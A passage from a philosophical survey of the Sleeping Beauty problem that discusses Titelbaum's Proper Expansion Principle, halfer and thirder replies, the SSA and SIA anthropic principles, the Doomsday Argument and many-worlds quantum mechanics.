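In the tenseless language, the drop to 1/3 comes from standard conditionalization on an ordinary fact. The Lewisian halfer therefore has to say that adding "Today is Monday" changes the result, and so reject the Proper Expansion Principle. The partial proof of the principle does not cover this case.

Halfers have a coherent reason to reject the Proper Expansion Principle. In *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr argues that evidence has a tenseless part and a self-locating part, and that one can offset the other. Dorr is a thirder, but a halfer could use this idea to say that "I wake on the red-paper day at some point" favours tails and "Today is the red-paper day" cancels the effect. The principle rules this out by treating "today" as just another name for the red-paper day.

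In *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, Schwarz offers a rule that would support the halfer. Under this rule, a person's new credence in a claim should equal her old credence that the claim would be true when she next received information, given the information she then receives. On Sunday, Beauty knows that she will next wake on Monday, when the paper is equally likely to be red whether the coin lands heads or tails. Seeing red therefore leaves her credence in heads at 1/2.

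In a comment on the post, Titelbaum objected that such rules require people to keep perfect track of time. If the rule looked five minutes ahead, someone who entered a sensory deprivation tank at noon would have to be certain at 12:05 that it was 12:05. Schwarz's rule instead looks ahead to the next time new information arrives, but Beauty would similarly wake up certain that it was Monday. Schwarz suggests that we might avoid this by treating tails as a case of branching, in which both awakenings directly follow Sunday.

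### Back to the original story

A halfer might accept the answer 1/3 for Technicolor Beauty but deny that it applies to the original story. Ackermans reports that arguments from altered versions of the story, including Titelbaum's, are especially open to this objection.

Titelbaum answers by considering the moment after Beauty wakes but before she looks at the paper. At that point the only difference from the original story is that she knows about her friend's plan, which tells her nothing about the coin. So her credence in heads should be the same as in the original. It should also be 1/3 conditional on her seeing red, by LC, because that is the credence she should have once she does see red. The same reasoning applies to blue. She is certain that she will see one or the other and not both, so

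P(heads) = 1/3 × P(red) + 1/3 × P(blue) = 1/3

This argument works against anyone who accepts conditionalization within a single morning, but a double halfer who follows Meacham or Halpern does not accept it. Before looking, such a Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads, both unconditionally and conditional on seeing red, but when she sees red, her credence drops to 1/3. It would also drop to 1/3 if she saw blue.

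Dorr makes this look very strange with a version in which the room has a skylight. The weather can be in any of n equally likely states, independently on each day. If Beauty conditionalizes only on the fact that she wakes at least once in the weather she sees, her credence in heads is

n / (3n − 1)

This is 1/2 if there is only one kind of weather, 2/5 if there are two and about 0.345 if there are ten. Now suppose she wakes with her eyes closed and knows she will soon open them. It seems absurd for her to have credence 1/2 in heads when she knows whatever she sees will justify lowering it. I think this is a serious objection to the double halfer, but it does not apply to a Lewisian who says her credence should stay at 1/2 after she looks.

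### Kim's Wednesday

Kim challenges the first route by making another small change to the story. The researchers no longer tell Beauty on Monday night what day it is. Instead, we consider her credence on Wednesday, when the experiment is over and she knows the day.

Between Sunday and Wednesday, Titelbaum's method leaves her credence in heads unchanged, at 1/2. Kim then compares Monday morning with Wednesday. On Monday morning Beauty doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, but she is certain that it is not Wednesday. "Today is Wednesday" therefore has a stand-in at both times, a contradiction and then a tautology. So do the other context-sensitive sentences in Kim's model, which concern her awakenings. Removing them all leaves a language in which she gains no relevant certainties and loses none, and the method gives

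credence in heads on Monday morning = credence in heads on Wednesday = 1/2

So the method that gave less than 1/2 when Beauty learned the day on Monday night now gives exactly 1/2. Kim argues that the difference between the stories is too slight to justify different answers, and that we should reject Titelbaum's theory. The 2013 restriction does not help, because the smaller language contains no context-sensitive sentences.

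In a 2015 reply, Titelbaum points out that Kim's model leaves out "Today is Monday". On Monday morning Beauty is unsure whether that sentence is true, and there is no sentence in Kim's language that she is certain has the same truth-value. The expansion that adds "Today is Monday" is therefore not proper, and the equation between Monday morning and Wednesday no longer follows. By the rule about which model to trust, we should then discard that equation.

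This removes the contradiction, but Kim's derivation still applies the Proper Expansion Principle correctly and reaches a result that Titelbaum considers wrong. The separate rule about trusting larger models protects the framework, but it works only if someone thinks of the missing sentence. The reply also leaves the framework with no verdict connecting Monday morning with Wednesday. Kim asked for an explanation of why Beauty must take "Today is Monday" into account, and Titelbaum answered that this demand "goes too far" because it is enough that adding the sentence changes the verdicts.

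The rule might also remove verdicts we want to keep. Kim considers adding "It is now 8 a.m. on Monday" to the model of a simpler story, in which Beauty knows on waking that it is Monday but not what time it is. Nothing in the original language can stand in for this sentence, so adding it removes the obvious verdict that her credence in heads stays the same. We can repair the model by also adding the tenseless sentence "Beauty wakes at 8 a.m. on Monday" as a stand-in. The Wednesday story differs in a principled way, because on Monday morning Beauty has no tenseless description of today and so no such repair is possible. Titelbaum also proves in his book that adding a claim cannot upset a verdict if the person's certainty about it never changes, which leaves critics fewer sentences to use as counterexamples.

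There is a better explanation of Wednesday in an earlier exchange. In 2008 Schwarz had argued that Titelbaum's method gives 1/2 on Wednesday if we start from Sunday and 1/3 if we start from Monday. Titelbaum replied that Beauty has stronger evidence on Wednesday than she had on Monday. His example used lights that dim, but the coloured papers show the same thing. On Wednesday Beauty remembers seeing red, and she knows that she can remember only her last awakening before Wednesday. She has therefore learned that her last awakening was on the red-paper day. Given heads and what she knew on Monday, this was certain, since she had only one awakening. Given tails, it had probability 1/2. Her credence in heads becomes

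(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

Schwarz accepted that there was no inconsistency. The calculation explains why a thirder's credence should go from 1/2 to 1/3 and back, but the formal reply to Kim does not.

A Lewisian halfer has more difficulty here. If she starts with credence 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each tails awakening, then rules out that the awakening she remembers was the first of two, her credence in heads rises to 2/3. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz defends the halfer's answer for Monday but finds 1/2 the intuitive answer for Wednesday. Schwarz argues for 1/2 by choosing the updating policy with the best expected accuracy, but does not know how to prove the result under one of the two main theories of rational choice.

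## What does the argument mean for anthropic reasoning?

Anthropic reasoning starts from the fact that evidence reaches people only if they exist and are in a position to receive it. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, compares this to a telephone poll, which cannot reach people without telephones. Beauty's problem has the same form on a small scale, because she can wonder about the coin only while she is awake, and the coin determines how often she wakes. Her answer therefore seems to bear on larger questions, such as how long humanity will last.

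### Two anthropic principles

Bostrom formulated the two best-known principles in 2002. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that people should reason as if they were random members of their reference class, the group of observers among whom they count themselves. A refined version replaces observers with observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's life. The Sleeping Beauty problem needs this version because Beauty is the only observer. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the claim that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Its defenders usually combine it with SSA.

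If the reference class is Beauty's awakenings, SSA gives heads and tails credence 1/2 each and divides the credence in tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. SIA weights each outcome by its number of awakenings, one for heads and two for tails, so each of the three awakenings gets credence 1/3.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
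| SSA alone | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The Proper Expansion Principle requires Beauty's credence in heads on Monday night to equal her credence on Sunday. This rules out Lewis's position, shown in the first row. The second row satisfies the requirement.

This counts against SSA only when the reference class is narrow. Suppose the class also contains N other observer-moments, including Sunday night. On waking, Beauty's credence in heads is then (N + 2)/(3N + 4), which approaches 1/3 as N grows. After she learns that it is Monday, her credence is (N + 2)/(2N + 3). SSA gives her the same credence on Sunday, since Sunday also occurs exactly once however the coin lands, so the two match as they should. But if Sunday night is the only observer-moment added (N = 1), that credence is 3/5, which conflicts with the Principal Principle before the experiment begins.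 Adding SIA removes the dependence on the reference class because, as Neal shows, the size of the class cancels out, provided it includes everyone who could have the same evidence.

### The Doomsday Argument

The choice between these principles matters most for the Doomsday Argument, which John Leslie developed and credited to the physicist Brandon Carter. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, gives a version with simple numbers. There is a 1/2 chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 1/2 chance that it lasts until 100 quadrillion have lived. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. By SSA, you were a million times more likely to have that birth rank if humanity dies out early. Your credence in early extinction should therefore be

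1,000,000 / 1,000,001

An early position is more probable if there are fewer positions to occupy. This reasoning leads Lewis's Beauty to raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

SIA cancels the effect. Before you learn your birth rank, your existence makes the larger population a million times more credible, and learning the rank brings your credence back to 1/2. But SIA has an awkward consequence of its own, which Bostrom calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. Suppose two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts ten intelligent species and the other ten trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA would favour the second theory by a trillion to one, and almost no experiment could change that opinion.

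### Cases with no earlier time

The Proper Expansion Principle supports the same answer as SIA for Beauty, but it doesn't settle this dispute. It relates a person's credences at different times, so it applies only if there was a time before she became unsure of her position.

In Titelbaum's doppelgänger story, the researchers copy Beauty if the coin lands tails, instead of waking her twice. On Sunday she is certain that she is the original. Suppose the researchers confirm this some time after she wakes. Because she is certain of it at both times, a tautology can replace "I am the original" at both, so her credence in heads after they tell her must equal her Sunday credence. When she first wakes, she is unsure whether she is the original, though she must be if the coin landed heads. As in the Monday-night argument, learning that she is the original divides her credence in heads by her earlier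 credence that she is the original. That earlier credence is less than 1, so her credence in heads on waking must be lower than it was on Sunday.

Strictly, the argument covers only the original. The copy seems to remember Sunday but had no credences then, because it did not exist yet. To extend the result to the copy, we need a further assumption, for example that people with the same evidence should have the same credences.

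Some philosophers would reject the argument even for the original. *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* (Builes 2020) defends the view that what people should believe now does not depend directly on what they believed earlier. One motive for this view is that rationality should not depend on puzzles about personal identity. Titelbaum classifies the Proper Expansion Principle as a constraint on how beliefs at different times relate, so anyone who shares Builes's view has a reason not to accept the principle as a basic rule. Builes argues that people who hold this view should be double halfers.

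In the Doomsday Argument, there is no earlier time to start from, because nobody had credences about the length of human history before existing and then woke up unsure of their birth rank. We could try to start instead from a hypothetical prior, meaning the credences someone would have without any evidence. Titelbaum's later updating rule makes this look natural. Wilson notes that, if each body of evidence permits only one set of credences, the rule is essentially equivalent to conditionalizing such a prior on one's current certainties.

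But the Proper Expansion Principle requires a context-insensitive stand-in for "I am the 70 billionth person", and the prior does not provide one. Someone with no evidence is unsure whether the sentence is true and has no other description of herself that could replace "I". "Today is Monday" likewise has no stand-in when Beauty first wakes.

We could instead choose a prior that already takes one's position for granted. Thomas suggests imagining an angel in heaven who has not yet looked at the universe but knows where he is. If the angel considers early and late extinction equally likely, and we use that judgment for people who know their birth rank, the Doomsday Argument fails. If we instead apply "equally likely" to someone who doesn't know who or when she is, then without SIA the argument succeeds. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the choice of prior, and the Proper Expansion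 Principle does not tell us which to choose. So the principle does not prove SIA, even though the two agree about Beauty.

### Updating on the world first

Another general rule avoids both SSA's rise to 2/3 and the thirder's drop to 1/3. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018, first presented in 2004) applies a method that Halpern and Mark Tuttle developed for systems in which agents may not know what time it is. Halpern attributes Beauty's difficulty to not knowing the time rather than to forgetting.

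The Halpern–Tuttle approach works like Meacham's rule and gives the double halfer's answers. Beauty updates her credences about what the world is like by conditionalizing only on the non-self-locating part of her evidence, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 throughout. (The original version left open how to divide the credence in a world among the times within it.) Titelbaum points out that the Relevance-Limiting Thesis is a theorem of this approach.

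Halpern's worry about the thirder's rule resembles Bostrom's example of the million awakenings. If tails leads to enough awakenings, even a thirder who was almost certain of heads on Sunday will wake up almost certain of tails.

Titelbaum objects that the Halpern–Tuttle approach makes trivial details relevant. If a fly buzzes into the room, or an experimenter coughs in the middle of a question, Beauty learns that this happens on at least one of her awakenings. That is more likely if she has two. Let the detail have probability q on each awakening, independently of the coin and of the other awakening. If the coin lands heads, the probability that she experiences it at least once is q. If it lands tails, the probability is 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q². Her credence in heads becomes

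q / (q + 2q − q²) = 1 / (3 − q)

If she was certain to notice the detail, q is 1 and her credence stays at 1/2. It falls to 0.4 if q is 1/2 and to about 0.334 if q is 1/100. Dorr's skylight is the special case in which q is 1/n. Seeing no fly also lowers her credence, though by less if flies are rare. When q is 1/100, a Beauty who sees no fly has credence 1/2.01, or about 0.498, so her credence falls whether or not she sees one.

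Any real awakening contains many such details, and their exact combination is very improbable. If Beauty conditionalizes on all of them, her credence in heads ends up very close to 1/3.

Neal accepts this consequence and builds a theory on it. In full non-indexical conditioning, people must conditionalize on everything they remember, however trivial, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists". Neal gives the example of an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, where each number is equally likely beforehand. You are one of the subjects, and you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you conditionalize only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 0.069. But if you include all your other memories, each subject has only a minute probability ε of matching you, so the probability that at least one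 of n subjects does is about nε. The probability of 20 subjects is then 20/210, or 0.095, the same as SSA and SIA together would give.

Neal thus blocks the Doomsday Argument without a reference class and without treating "I exist" as a special kind of evidence. The approximation fails in a universe so large that it probably contains exact duplicates of you, a case Neal sets aside for most of the paper. The same problem arises for Titelbaum's original Beauty. She knew on Sunday exactly what she would experience, so q is 1 and Neal's rule gives 1/2. The rule makes Beauty a thirder only if the two awakenings differ in some way.

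In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) argues against the rule in that idealized setting. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering Monday on Tuesday. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She sees heads but cannot tell which coin she is looking at. How confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

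Her credence that the coins match should surely be 1/2, since seeing one fair coin gives her no evidence about whether it matches the other. But under the Halpern–Tuttle approach, seeing heads rules out only the world in which both coins landed tails. The other three worlds remain equally likely, and the coins match in only one of them, so her credence should be 1/3. The approach also gives 1/3 if she sees tails, so she knows on Sunday that she will become less confident of a match whatever she sees. If the researchers then tell her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2, whichever day they name. She loses no memories between seeing the coin and learning the day.

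The thirder's rule gives 1/2, because the world with two heads contains two of the four awakenings on which she sees heads. Neal's rule gives close to 1/2 if her awakenings have enough independent detail. If the other details have joint probability q, her credence in a match is (2 − q)/(4 − q), which approaches 1/2 as q shrinks. The example is therefore most damaging to someone who defends 1/2 in the original problem by supposing that the awakenings are exactly alike.

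Conitzer considers whether halfers could avoid the problem by treating the current awakening as a random sample from Beauty's awakenings in the actual world, which is effectively SSA. This gives the right answer about the two coins. But suppose the researchers instead let her sleep whenever that day's coin lands tails. When she sees heads, her credence in a match falls from 1/2 to 1/3, only because of what the researchers would have done if that day's coin had landed tails.

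### Best update or best-supported belief

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, suggests that thirders and halfers are answering different questions. Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3, because her knowledge of the experiment supports the four combinations of coin result and day equally, and being awake rules out heads-and-Tuesday. But Schwarz thinks the best way for her to update her Sunday beliefs leads to a credence of 1/2 in heads.

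The argument depends on accuracy, the closeness of credences to the truth. One standard measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. If Beauty wakes with credence h in heads, her inaccuracy is (1 − h)² if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, it is h² on each of two awakenings. As Builes explains, following Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton, the best credence depends on how we combine those two:

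| How the tails awakenings count | Expected inaccuracy | Best h |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | ½(1 − h)² + ½(2h²) | 1/3 |
| Average them | ½(1 − h)² + ½h² | 1/2 |

Schwarz argues for averaging with a story about Fred, who will be teleported in his sleep to one moon if a coin lands heads and to two moons if it lands tails. If we add instead, he should wake up with credence 2/3 in tails. Schwarz finds this implausible because Fred would foresee the change the evening before, even though nothing threatens his rationality. The objection is serious, but thirders about duplication cases already accept that result. Schwarz concedes that accuracy can't settle the dispute, which is about how to measure accuracy.

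Averaging also has a drawback. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, Schwarz's method gives her a credence of 2/3 in heads, so it violates the Proper Expansion Principle, just as Lewis's does. Schwarz accepts this because Beauty may lose information, and rules for ideal reasoners need not apply to her. Titelbaum answers the worry about memory loss by arguing that the threat doesn't make her lose any certainties before Tuesday. Schwarz thinks the threat matters anyway, because whatever belief she adopts on Monday will return on Tuesday if the coin lands tails.

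### Chance in place of SIA

Thomas defends one-third with a revised Principal Principle, which says that credences should match the known chances whenever a person's evidence leaves exactly one position open to her in each possible world. Beauty's evidence meets this condition on Sunday and after she learns that it is Monday, so her credence in heads should be 1/2 both times. Her evidence doesn't meet it when she first wakes, because if the coin landed tails, it could be either of two days.

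Now suppose she learned "either heads and Monday, or tails and Tuesday". That would also leave one position in each world, so her credence in heads should again be 1/2. By conditionalization, heads-and-Monday must be as credible on waking as each of the tails awakenings, so all three get credence 1/3. Thomas needs no separate principle of indifference between the two tails awakenings. The revised principle assumes that her credence in heads should still match the chance after she learns "Today is Monday". Lewis rejected that step in Elga's argument, and Titelbaum avoided it.

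This principle applies to the Doomsday Argument without needing an earlier time. Once you know that you are the 70 billionth person, you have one position in each possible history, so your credence in early extinction should equal the chance, 1/2. It follows that someone who did not know her birth rank should be enormously confident that humanity will last. This does not trouble Thomas, because a person with almost no idea who or when she is would be in a very strange situation.

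The argument's implications are more troubling when people have duplicates. Suppose the larger population consists of a million widely separated copies of the smaller one. Your evidence then fits a million people if humanity lasts and only one if it does not, so you should be almost certain that it will last. Thomas accepts this conclusion but calls it the least satisfying part of the theory. The principle also applies only where there are chances, so the Presumptuous Philosopher cannot directly use it to compare two theories when no chance process decided between them.

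### Many-worlds quantum mechanics

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each on its own branch of the universe. Darren Bradley has argued that this is a problem for thirders. In an example that Builes reports, an experimenter is about to make a measurement with two equally likely outcomes. She gives credence 1/2 to many-worlds and 1/2 to a rival theory on which only one outcome happens. If she treats branches as a thirder treats awakenings, seeing either outcome raises her credence in many-worlds to 2/3. Ten such measurements would raise it to 1,024/1,025. Bradley remarks that, on this reasoning, the ancients could have found overwhelming evidence for many-worlds by thinking of the idea and watching the weather.

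According to Wilson, Titelbaum argues in *Quitting Certainties* that his framework is compatible with the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of outcomes, and that merely observing an outcome does not automatically confirm the many-worlds interpretation. This argument assumes that someone who expects the universe to branch can still have something like a degree of belief about which outcome she will see.

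Wilson objects that a model with a similar structure, applied to Technicolor Beauty, would give the halfer's answer. He thinks that Titelbaum could explain why that model is wrong for Beauty, but that the book does not, which leaves unexplained where the analogy between the two cases fails. This matters because a thirder who is allowed to use such a model for branches needs a reason not to use it for awakenings.

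Personal identity may explain why Beauty's case differs from the experimenter's. Builes notes that Titelbaum's result depends on a view, derived from Lewis, on which two observers already exist before the measurement and each later sees one outcome. "I will see the first outcome" then has probability 1/2 on both theories, so learning that it is true favours neither. Beauty is one person throughout, and if the coin lands tails she sees both papers. But if the experimenter is identical to both later observers, or to neither, Titelbaum's framework no longer gives the result he wants. What the experimenter should believe about physics would then depend on a disputed question about personal identity.

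Builes reports that Wilson also proposes that the cases differ because a chance event decides how Beauty's coin lands, whereas none decides which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. This difference could help a thirder who relies on chance, as Thomas does. It is less useful to Titelbaum, because his argument about Monday night lowers Beauty's credence in heads without using any facts about chance.
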